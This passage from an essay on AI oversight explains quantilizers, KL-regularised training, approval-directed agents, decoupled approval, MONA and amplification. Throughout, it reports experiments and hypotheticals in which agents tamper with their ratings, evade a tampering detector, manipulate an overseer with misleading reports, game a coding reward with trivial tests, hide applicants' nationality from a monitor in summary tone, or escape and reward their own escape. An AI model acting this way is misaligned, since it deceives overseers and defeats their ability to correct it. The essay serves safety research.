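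The safety guarantee follows from one line of arithmetic. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/*q*, so for every action *a*,

P(agent takes *a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

If a person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. The expected harm from relying on the agent is likewise at most 100 times that from relying on the person, however inaccurate the agent's score is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee does better by the agent's own score.

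The table applies the method to the 1,000 actions above, ten of them harmful, with every action equally likely under γ.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a harmful action with the errors above | Worst case, whatever the errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.3% | 10% |
| At random from the top 1% | 2% | 100% |
| The highest predicted rating | 13% | 100% |

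Sampling from the top tenth is safer here than choosing at random, because the ratings are good enough to exclude most of the harmful actions. The last column shows the case Yudkowsky raised, in which the model is so wrong that it ranks all ten harmful actions highest. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks one of them 10% of the time, which is still unacceptable if the harm is severe.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One concern is that quantilizing each of 20 decisions separately with *q* = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times more likely than under γ. MIRI adds that the method depends strongly on how the designers specify γ. In practice, γ would probably be a learned model of human behaviour, so the guarantee would apply to the model and not to the people it imitates.

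### Close to the model but far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined this gap for the method developers commonly use to train language models. Developers first train a base model to imitate human text. They then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier with the block-stacking robot. The trained agent stays close to the base model, which is close to the people it imitates, so it seems the agent should stay close to them too.

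That inference is invalid. Suppose a trusted person never takes some terrible action, but an imitation model gives it a probability of 0.01 because it has too little data to rule the action out. The divergence of the person from the model is only about 0.01. An agent that matches the model, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, who never takes it.

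The paper's main theorem shows that new situations make this much worse. It considers an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves, giving shorter hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis that fits the person's record, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened, and afterwards predicts whatever earns nearly the most reward. The record can't distinguish the two. The second is longer, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost without restraint, at a total cost of roughly

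KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ) + *d* bits

*K* of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *U* is the agent's measure of success, *E* is the new event, *v* is the level of success the agent aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. If the sum were, to use an invented figure, 30 bits, the altered hypothesis would keep about a billionth of the original's weight. This penalty of 30 bits, or about 21 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms), would apply only once in the agent's lifetime.

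More training data barely helps. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened before do happen, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base model. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance early on to establish a pattern of saying nothing. Continuing the silence then added almost no divergence, and the student's empty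 replies reliably scored a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success.

A limit of 10 nats allows a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 picked the base model over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of transcript comparisons. A silent teacher is a harmless failure, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple. It did confirm that an agent optimising for reward can regularly do what an imitation model would do only rarely.

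The result is most directly relevant to agents that combine imitation with a search for high scores. An imitation learner that only samples from its model would take a one-in-a-billion action about once in a billion decisions. A quantilizer with a learned γ falls between these two kinds of agent. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to something the person would never do, a 0.01-quantilizer might do it once in 10,000 decisions.

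### Asking when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. The next table shows the calculation for three invented, equally plausible models of the manager.

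| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana to move her appointment | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
| Propose another time | 0.30 | 0.399 | 0.48 | 0.393 | 0.30 |
| Delete Dana's appointment | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses' probabilities, which gives deletion a 0.7% chance that a reward-seeking agent could exploit. The cautious imitator uses the minimum, so it gives deletion no chance and asks for help 20% of the time. If one of the hypotheses is true, the minimum cannot exceed the real person's probability, so an agent with a limited divergence from this imitator is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. Requests for help also become rare, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited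 future. The chance of asking can therefore exceed 10% only a finite number of times.

Nobody can run this imitator as defined, because it has to consider far too many hypotheses. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe could happen, since every model could miss the same possibility. The method also needs a person available to answer, and keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

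Christiano's agent instead consults the overseer because it predicts that the overseer would approve of being asked. An agent with a confident but mistaken model may never make that prediction. His essay on Arbital therefore recommends that in high-stakes situations the overseer should sometimes require the agent to consult him even when it already knows the answer. The agent then learns to ask when the stakes are high, including when it mistakenly believes it knows what the overseer wants. This works only if the agent's model can recognise high-stakes situations.

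## Whether the agent would manipulate the person who judges it

Consulting the overseer is a safeguard only if her answers are her own. Instead of acting well, an agent might earn approval by misleading or pressuring her, or by altering the record of what she said. A mild form of this already exists in language models trained on human ratings, which, as Farquhar and colleagues note, can learn to tell users what they want to hear.

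Suppose the office assistant could send the manager a misleading report that makes its riskiest shortcuts look brilliant. The table gives invented ratings for sending the report and for doing ordinary work instead.

| Action | Her rating if she has not read the report | Her rating if she has |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Send the misleading report | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises the approval it will later receive sends the report, because doing so changes the manager who will rate it, and the later rating would be 1.00, compared with 0.85 for continuing its work. An agent that goes by the manager's current judgement continues its work, because the manager now rates sending the report at only 0.05.

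### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) divides wireheading into two problems.

In the easy problem, a program calculates the score. A standard reinforcement learner picks actions that it predicts will increase the reward it receives, so it gains by editing the program. Designers can avoid this by having the agent evaluate its plans with the current program. A plan to edit the program then scores badly, because the edit doesn't increase what the program measures.

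The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person. The program has to define "how much the human likes this plan", and an agent can usually increase that quantity by manipulating the human. Approval-directed agents use the earlier trick with the human in place of the program, so the overseer as she is now evaluates the plan. She would object to a plan to brainwash her, even though she would praise it afterwards.

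Demski prefers this to a list of penalties because nobody can write a complete list. Designers would have to foresee every kind of manipulation, and the agent would keep getting smarter while the penalties stayed the same. He acknowledges that the change makes everything depend on a learned model of human judgement and gives up some of the advantages of planning ahead.

Relying on the present overseer's judgement also protects her only from being changed, not from plans that already look good to her for bad reasons.

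### When Christiano's agent would still tamper

An agent that learns from examples is hard to tie to the present overseer's judgement, because the person who labels its actions may do so after it has acted. On Arbital, Christiano describes a version of the agent Arthur that works this way. Hugh, the overseer, can later enter a rating for any moment and any action, including actions Arthur did not take. If Arthur is clever enough, he learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will eventually enter.

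Christiano nevertheless claimed that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. One reader doubted the claim, suggesting that if an argument would change Hugh's values and make him give Arthur top marks, Arthur would show it to him, just as an AIXI that looked only one step ahead would.

Christiano replied that choosing an action can change two things, which action Hugh rates and what Hugh is like when he rates it. AIXI takes both changes into account. Arthur makes one forecast of what Hugh will be like and compares all the actions under that forecast. In the office example, let *h* be the assistant's probability that the manager will have read the misleading report by the time she enters her ratings. The assistant then compares

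ordinary work: 0.85(1 − *h*) + 0.10*h*

sending the report: 0.05(1 − *h*) + 1.00*h*

The two are equal when *h* is about 0.47. The assistant does its ordinary work when *h* is lower and sends the report when it is higher.

The manager reads the report only if the assistant sends it, so *h* is in effect the assistant's forecast of its own behaviour. If it expects not to send the report, it compares 0.85 with 0.05 and doesn't send it, and if it expects to send it, it compares 0.10 with 1.00 and does. Christiano accepted that tampering could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way, and said it was hard to know which outcome would occur. He still saw a real difference from AIXI, which would send the report in this case whatever it expected.

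Arthur has a reason to influence Hugh only when doing so changes the order in which Hugh ranks the actions. In another of Christiano's examples, one action would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first whether or not his ratings are raised. Arthur therefore takes the second action.

Outsiders can also exploit the design. If Arthur expects someone to seize the terminal where Hugh enters ratings and reward actions that helped them seize it, he has a reason to help. Christiano thought this was the main remaining weakness. In an especially awkward version, a future Arthur escapes and enters favourable ratings for the steps that led to his escape.

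He relied mostly on two other protections. One is to keep actions small, so that no single action is a complete plan for taking control. The actions must be limited in effect, not just quick to carry out, because, as the same reader pointed out, one action could launch a network attack that cuts Hugh off immediately and then takes as long as necessary to reach the terminal.

The other protection is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. In the office example, this leaves only the middle column of the table, and the assistant's forecast of its own behaviour no longer matters. Designers could do this by making the agent describe each action and wait for a rating before acting, but no person could rate every decision fast enough. Christiano conceded that learning from examples was by far the weakest version of his proposal, and wrote on Arbital that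 he wouldn't want to use it where the stakes were high.

### Asking about one action while taking another

A research team at DeepMind found a way to get much of the benefit of rating actions beforehand without making the agent wait. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that the agent takes from the action that the overseer rates. Each round of training goes like this:

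1. The agent draws an action at random from its current policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action) and carries it out.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the overseer about that one. The two may happen to be the same.
3. The overseer rates the action in the question. The agent's own action may already have corrupted the rating by the time it arrives.
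4. The learning algorithm uses the rating to adjust the probability of the action in the question, and leaves the action taken out of the calculation.

Suppose the assistant can alter the manager's rating form so that it adds one point to every rating. The manager would rate altering the form 0.05 and ordinary work 0.85. If the assistant currently picks each action half the time, four cases are equally likely.

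| Action taken | Action in the question | True rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Ordinary work | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary work | Alter the form | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alter the form | Ordinary work | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Alter the form | Alter the form | 0.05 | 1.05 |

In ordinary training, the overseer always rates the action just taken, so only the top and bottom rows occur. Altering the form gets 1.05 and ordinary work gets 0.85, so the assistant learns to alter the form. With decoupling, all four rows occur. Ratings average 1.35 for questions about ordinary work and 0.55 for questions about altering the form. The tampering raises both averages by 0.50, so the gap between them is still 0.80, the same as the gap between the true ratings.

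The general argument is short. Let δ(*k*) be the true rating of the action *k* in the question, *c* the amount that tampering adds, and π(*k*) the probability of *k* under the policy. Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change the policy in proportion to the recorded rating times ∇log π(*k*), the direction that makes *k* more likely. Because *c* depends on the action taken and the agent drew *k* independently,

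E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)]

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly what it would learn if nobody could tamper. For Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action, Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the estimated values converge to the differences between the true ratings. Their proof requires a correction because the algorithm updates some actions more often than others.

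These results assume that the overseer's true ratings are accurate, including about long-term consequences, and that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action she might be asked about. Some restriction on tampering is unavoidable, because the agent would have nothing to learn from if tampering could replace every rating with a constant. But Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings.

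The misleading report is such an action. If the assistant sends it with probability *p*, and the manager answers each question after reading whatever she was sent, then the average recorded ratings are

ordinary work: 0.85 − 0.75*p*

sending the report: 0.05 + 0.95*p*

These are the same expressions as in Christiano's case, with *p* in place of *h*. Decoupled training makes the report rarer if the assistant initially sends it less than 47% of the time, and more common otherwise. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step, but leave the proof to future work.

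This is somewhat reassuring, since an assistant that has never learned to manipulate people will rarely do it by chance, but not if the effect of manipulation is permanent. A single report that permanently changed the manager's mind would put all her later ratings in the right-hand column of the first table, and training would then favour sending more reports. Decoupling works well against an agent that tampers with the recorded ratings, but much less well against one that can persuade the person who gives them.

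### Agents that could move their own ratings

The team tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores each rating as the distance between two blocks. An agent that pushes or throws a block therefore changes the feedback it receives. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10.

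A neural network supplied the approval ratings. The researchers had trained it beforehand, out of the agents' reach, on the true rewards, and had not trained it to give tampering lower ratings. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
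| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure.

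Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The plain approval agents maximised the rating of each action alone, and they tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. The approval network also gave them much richer feedback than the ordinary learner got, so looking only one step ahead may not explain all of their improvement. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because two pairs of agents differed only in whether they used it. It cut tampering from 26% to 12% in one pair and from 18% to 6% in the other.

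The detector illustrates Demski's point about penalties. It flagged 98% of the episodes of a separate agent that had learned to tamper while training without the detector. When the researchers trained an agent against the detector, that agent learned a different method. It turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each result averages only two training runs, and no human gave any ratings. People might find decoupled questions harder to answer, because they would have to imagine what would follow from an action that nobody took. No agent in REALab could talk to its overseer, so the experiment doesn't test persuasion.

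### Rewarding one step at a time

The plain approval agents in REALab took opportunities to tamper but did not create them. MONA, which rewards each step with an immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness, is designed mainly to provide that limited kind of protection. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to get a high total reward for an undesired strategy. For example, an agent might first weaken the test and then pass it.

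Farquhar and colleagues describe training with a causal diagram and prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the reward and approval for that step. It therefore gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer at a later step, though they acknowledge that it can still gain by deceiving her about the current action.

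In the experiments, the MONA agents and the ordinary agents received the same rewards for the same steps. They differed only in whether rewards from later steps also affected the training of earlier ones. Neither agent had a better-informed overseer, so the comparison isolates the effect of this difference in training.

In the first experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code earned a reward for each of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each kind of agent ten times.

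After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The prompt told both agents to be bad programmers, because the model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. The researchers believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

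The second experiment compared MONA with ordinary training on the loan applications described earlier. By design, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about that much. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor checking the summaries for references to nationality found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

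The ordinary agent had learned to write more doubtful summaries for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. Early in training, an untrained copy of the model could pick up these hints almost as well as the agent. Later, the agent became better than the copy at reading its own summaries, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

The researchers tested longer sequences of actions in a small grid called Camera Dropbox. An agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and score twice. The researchers computed the approval ratings from a policy that behaves as intended, then added varying amounts of noise to imitate an imperfect overseer.

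Only the agents that looked more than one step ahead blocked the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent fail at the task more often, but did not make it block the camera. The researchers also started one neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. Because this agent was already blocking the camera when training began, MONA must have removed the reward for doing so, not just kept the agent from discovering how.

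### The cost of looking one step ahead

An agent trained this way gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would have rated it poorly at the time.

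The agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If the approval ratings accurately reflect how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. An imitation learner can only match the expert. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible strategy, but the overseer would have to know how good every position is.

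Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In the grid, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could safely look further ahead when more boxes were needed. This approach is hard to use in real tasks because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest way to cheat takes.

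MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit in one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could read its own tests and write code that simply returned the expected answers. The misleading report to the manager is another one-step trick. Farquhar and colleagues warn that keeping steps small enough to prevent serious harm could severely restrict very capable systems. Decoupled questions, or ratings given before the agent acts, address some one-step tricks, so they would complement MONA.

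The paper offers no guarantee even against longer tricks. A short-sighted agent can stumble on the first part of a trick because that part earns approval by itself. An agent may also pursue goals that its reward never encouraged. The authors consider stumbling into a trick much less dangerous than actively searching for one, which seems right, since long deceptions that work rarely happen by luck.

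### Who supplies the foresight

The method works only if the overseer's approval reflects what she expects to happen, not what happened. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. This is restrictive because she has to be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect that in many cases it will be right to ask a looser question about how useful the action looks if the agent carries on from there. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the final result and scores the action by it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

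Using better forecasters as a compromise can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent sets up a prediction market on how well each summary will do. Traders may notice that the summaries contain hidden hints about nationality and bet that the agent will score well. The overseer sees an accurate forecast in the high price, but wrongly approves the summary without learning why the traders liked it.

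In most real uses, a learned model would give the approval, and the original grid experiments only imitated its errors with random noise. Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) independently reproduced the experiments and also replaced the computed ratings with several alternatives, including deliberately wrong ones and ones learned from data. Heath confirmed that ordinary training leads to camera-blocking. Calibrated learned approval kept cheating low, but the agents optimised the intended task less fully. Doing too little is the kind of failure Christiano hoped for, but an agent in a grid with two boxes has no way to manipulate its judge.

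## Approval of the agent's inner steps, and how it could exceed its judge

An approval-directed agent would give up moves like AlphaGo's because, as Christiano accepted in his essay on Arbital, it decides only as well as the weaker of itself and its overseer. Suppose a chess agent can look twelve moves ahead and its overseer can look four. The agent will play about four moves deep, because an advantage that appears on the ninth move adds nothing to the overseer's rating. It would play no deeper if the abilities were reversed, because the overseer would recognise the better move but the agent couldn't find it.

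Unless this cap could be raised, the design would save labour but never produce a better decision than the overseer's. Christiano suggested several ways to raise it.

### A better overseer than the one at the desk

The agent predicts most ratings instead of collecting them, so the overseer in the definition can be more capable than the real one. She can have an afternoon to consider a decision that the agent makes in a second, along with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

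These improvements have drawbacks. A model can learn what she would say after five hours only if its training contains some evidence of such judgements. Two thousand labels at five hours each would take her 10,000 hours, or about five working years. She would more likely give most labels quickly and a few slowly, and the model would have to generalise from one kind to the other. Hindsight has a different problem, because an overseer who knows how things turned out may just judge the outcome, which MONA's approval ratings are meant to avoid.

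Very long reflection might also change the person doing it. Christiano worried that someone who thought about a question for an extremely long time might care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what he would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions".

A bigger gain could come from dividing decisions into small parts. In Christiano's essay, the overseer, Hugh, can rate a chess program's choices of which line of play to examine next, rather than its moves. A player who sees only four moves ahead can still judge which position deserves a closer look, and enough of these judgements could produce a search twelve moves deep. If the agent, Arthur, makes billions of small choices a second, and Hugh could in principle think hard about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

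Christiano accepted that such a system might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and called this "a feature, not a bug". But Hugh can't check such decisions directly, so he has to trust that steps he approves of lead to a result he would approve of. Christiano expected this to hold if Hugh's judgements are coherent.

### Using each agent to oversee the next

The agents can also help with the judging. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him with ratings, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. Christiano wanted agent and overseer to improve together in small steps. Each overseer would then only have to recognise an improvement and approve of the move to a more capable overseer, whereas choosing a goal for an extremely powerful agent might require someone who could evaluate the entire future of the universe.

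Iterated amplification turns this idea into a training procedure. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(*M*) for a human who answers a question with a model *M* to consult. In the simplest version, developers train a model to imitate Amp(*M*), let the human consult the new model, and repeat:

*M*ₙ₊₁ imitates Amp(*M*ₙ)

Suppose an overseer can read 20 pages carefully in one sitting, and the first model learns to condense 20 pages into one as she would. With 20 copies of the model, she can cover 400 pages by reading 20 one-page summaries. The next model learns to condense those 400 pages into one, and so on. Assume each summary preserves an important clause 98% of the time.

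| Rounds of training | Pages the overseer can cover | Chance that an important clause reaches her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 400 | 98% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 5 | 64 million | 90% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that the work can be split into independent parts. A clause on page 3 and another on page 390 may be ruinous only in combination, and then the danger would appear in neither summary.

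Yudkowsky made a similar objection to amplification. He imagined workers who each last one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how they could jointly invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might do it by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not influence what the program did. Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He planned to start with weak agents that are not optimising for anything harmful, and to combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. He thought the dispute was about how far people can break thinking into pieces, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

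Hubinger also analyses a version closer to Arthur, in which developers train each model to maximise the approval of Amp(*M*) rather than to imitate it. With unlimited data and perfect training, the imitation version would behave like a vast tree of people consulting one another, so its safety would depend on those people. The approval version places models between the people, and each of those models has been trained to win a human's approval. This could make the system more capable, since people are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one. It also directly rewards a model for fooling its judge. People will notice bad ideas that fail within days, but if the failures take years, the approval version may look better than it is.

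Small steps keep the judge close in ability to the agent it judges. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies similar caution to a much larger handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors and also make strategic decisions. It recommends deferring only to AIs slightly more capable than the minimum needed. Christiano's scheme requires less trust in any one system because it keeps a human in every round.

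### Approving how the agent thinks

The office assistant has to predict the manager's ratings, and it could do this better by reading her private messages. Suppose reading them would cut its average error from 0.08 to 0.03, but she would rate the snooping itself at 0.05. If the assistant chooses its prediction methods purely for accuracy, it reads the messages. Its visible actions are then approval-directed, but internally it pursues the goal of accurate prediction by any effective means.

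Christiano's remedy is internal approval-direction, in which the agent also chooses its reasoning steps because the overseer would approve of them. The assistant leaves the messages alone and accepts the larger error. Christiano argued that this would also stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in the ratings. A search for plans that the manager would misunderstand might find one she would rate 0.95. But she would object to the search, so the assistant would never run it.

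One reader replied that this only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings from the agent's actions to its inner steps. The manager would have to recognise a harmful search from its individual steps, and a step such as "compare the wording of forty past requests" looks innocent. According to IssaRice, one of Christiano's answers to such worries is to require that the overseer be much smarter than the agent in training. Internal approval-direction therefore depends on amplification, or something like it, to supply an overseer who can tell a bad step from a good one.

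Approval also can't govern every step. To work out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of its memory to another, a computer has to move other numbers, and checking those moves would require still more. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs have the same limit. A chess program moves a number because that is its next instruction, even if the programmer chose the instruction to help it win. In an approval-directed agent, approval would guide the choice of instructions and rules of thumb, which the agent would then simply follow.

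He added that in many cases, perhaps most, both kinds of agent would end up with the same rules, because people deciding what a piece of software should do next often ask what result they want. This answers the regress, but where the rules are the same, an approval-directed agent's inner steps are no safer than a goal-directed agent's. The two agents differ when they revise their rules. A goal-directed agent would keep the rule "read anything that improves the forecast" because it makes the forecast more accurate, while an approval-directed agent would drop it because the manager would not approve of it.

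Data on approval is scarce. A system can learn that X leads to Y from any record of events, but it needs a person to tell it that she approves of X. Christiano considered this a typical AI problem that the usual techniques could address, and thought approval could even be easier to learn than consequences in some cases. He gave the example of a function he had recently written, which used a mediocre rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also have decided when to ask him for more labels.

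That works for one function with two options. The problem seems harder on a large scale, since developers of the process reward models described earlier have often replaced human judgements of reasoning steps with labels calculated from final answers.

### Steps that no human can read

A long-lived agent has to store and manipulate large amounts of information, and the most efficient encoding will often mean nothing to a person. If the overseer can't read the encoding, she can't rate what the agent does with it.

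Christiano proposed training a translator in both directions. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into a photograph. The overseer never sees the code, but she can say whether the reconstruction is good, and her answers train both parts. Suppose the agent then applies an operation *f* to a code *z*, meant to change the season in the picture from winter to summer. She compares

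decode(*z*) with decode(*f*(*z*))

and rates whether the second picture is a proper summer version of the first. She can judge the operation as if she could read the code.

However, efficient codes may become enormous when translated. If each code at one level stands for up to 1,000 simpler ones, a single code can unpack into a million pieces across two levels, far more than anyone could read. Christiano's solution again relies on amplification, with the overseer working alongside an agent that already understands the level below to train the next encoder and agent. He thought the proposal showed that unreadable codes are no obstacle in principle, but he did not know whether it was realistic.

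A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the code contains nothing else. In the loan experiment, an agent hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of summaries that anyone could read. A code that nobody can read gives an agent much more room to do this, and the overseer sees only the picture the decoder reconstructs from it.

### Goals that return inside the agent

Even if the overseer could inspect every step, the agent might need goal-directed reasoning to predict her. In Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, Yudkowsky describes a standard agent as one that repeatedly observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses among them by how much it values those effects, and acts. An imitation learner replaces the forecasting and choosing with trying to output what a person would. Yudkowsky doubts that designers could remove parts of this loop so cleanly.

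One of his hypothetical failures is an AI that only estimates probabilities. It can't choose its next thought by considering where the thought will lead, so it manages its own reasoning badly and loses out to systems that can. He called this design "safe but useless, much like a rock". Internal approval-direction is meant to avoid this by giving the agent another way to choose its next thought. Whether it would work as well as considering where thoughts lead depends on how much the overseer knows about productive thinking.

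In his other cases, goal-directed behaviour reappears. People reason about consequences, so a system that imitates them closely may have to do so too, and then "the implied dangers end up pretty much the same". If a system is trained only to repeat rewarded behaviour, the best policies might also model consequences internally. That reasoning would happen in a part of the program that its designers can't easily see.

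Hubinger gives some support to the idea that prediction and planning are hard to separate. He thinks it likely that any world model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" runs some kind of optimisation to do so. For example, a program that predicts a grandmaster's next move has to be good at finding strong moves.

But planning inside a prediction is dangerous only when it serves an aim other than the overseer's. When the assistant predicts how the manager would arrange a meeting, the plan it works out serves her aims. The need to model planners doesn't by itself show that the planning will serve some other aim, but IssaRice's summary describes how it might. If the best way to predict the overseer involves creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, those processes might eventually overpower the act-based layer around them. The agent would then be unstable,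 even if it behaved well at first.

Christiano had mentioned a related possibility in his 2014 essay, that the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that mimics them in order to influence Arthur. He listed it among exceptions that "mostly seem quite obscure". But one of his three biggest concerns was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important one to follow up. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

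Several of the replies in IssaRice's summary don't fully answer this worry. Actions that are obviously catastrophic will look bad to the overseer, but a hidden process could behave well until it had a chance to do something she couldn't evaluate. Judging single actions blocks a harmful sequence only if at least one of its steps looks bad. Internal approval-direction would address the problem directly, if designers can influence the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

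Christiano at first doubted that searching over whole agents and selecting those that behaved well could produce approval-directed agents. Such a search gives no control over an agent's internal workings, and an agent that maximises approval in tests need not do so elsewhere, just as people do not reliably maximise their number of descendants. He later withdrew this conclusion, writing that such a search, or gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks), could probably produce them. He made it a priority either to handle that case or to find out exactly what prevented it.

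Christiano's broader strategy was to turn almost every such difficulty into a learning problem. In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he gave the example of a human who rejects plans with huge side effects, so that the agent learns to avoid them. He argued that hand-written solutions had a worse record than learned ones, and that later researchers would have better learning systems for whatever remained. Which parts of the problem are hard then becomes an empirical question. Yudkowsky feared that if simple systems showed faults, Christiano might expect greater predictive power to fix them, and that even if he was right, a disaster might happen first. Yudkowsky also put more weight on understanding how a system works before relying on it, though he did not object to pursuing both approaches.

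### An analogy with pride

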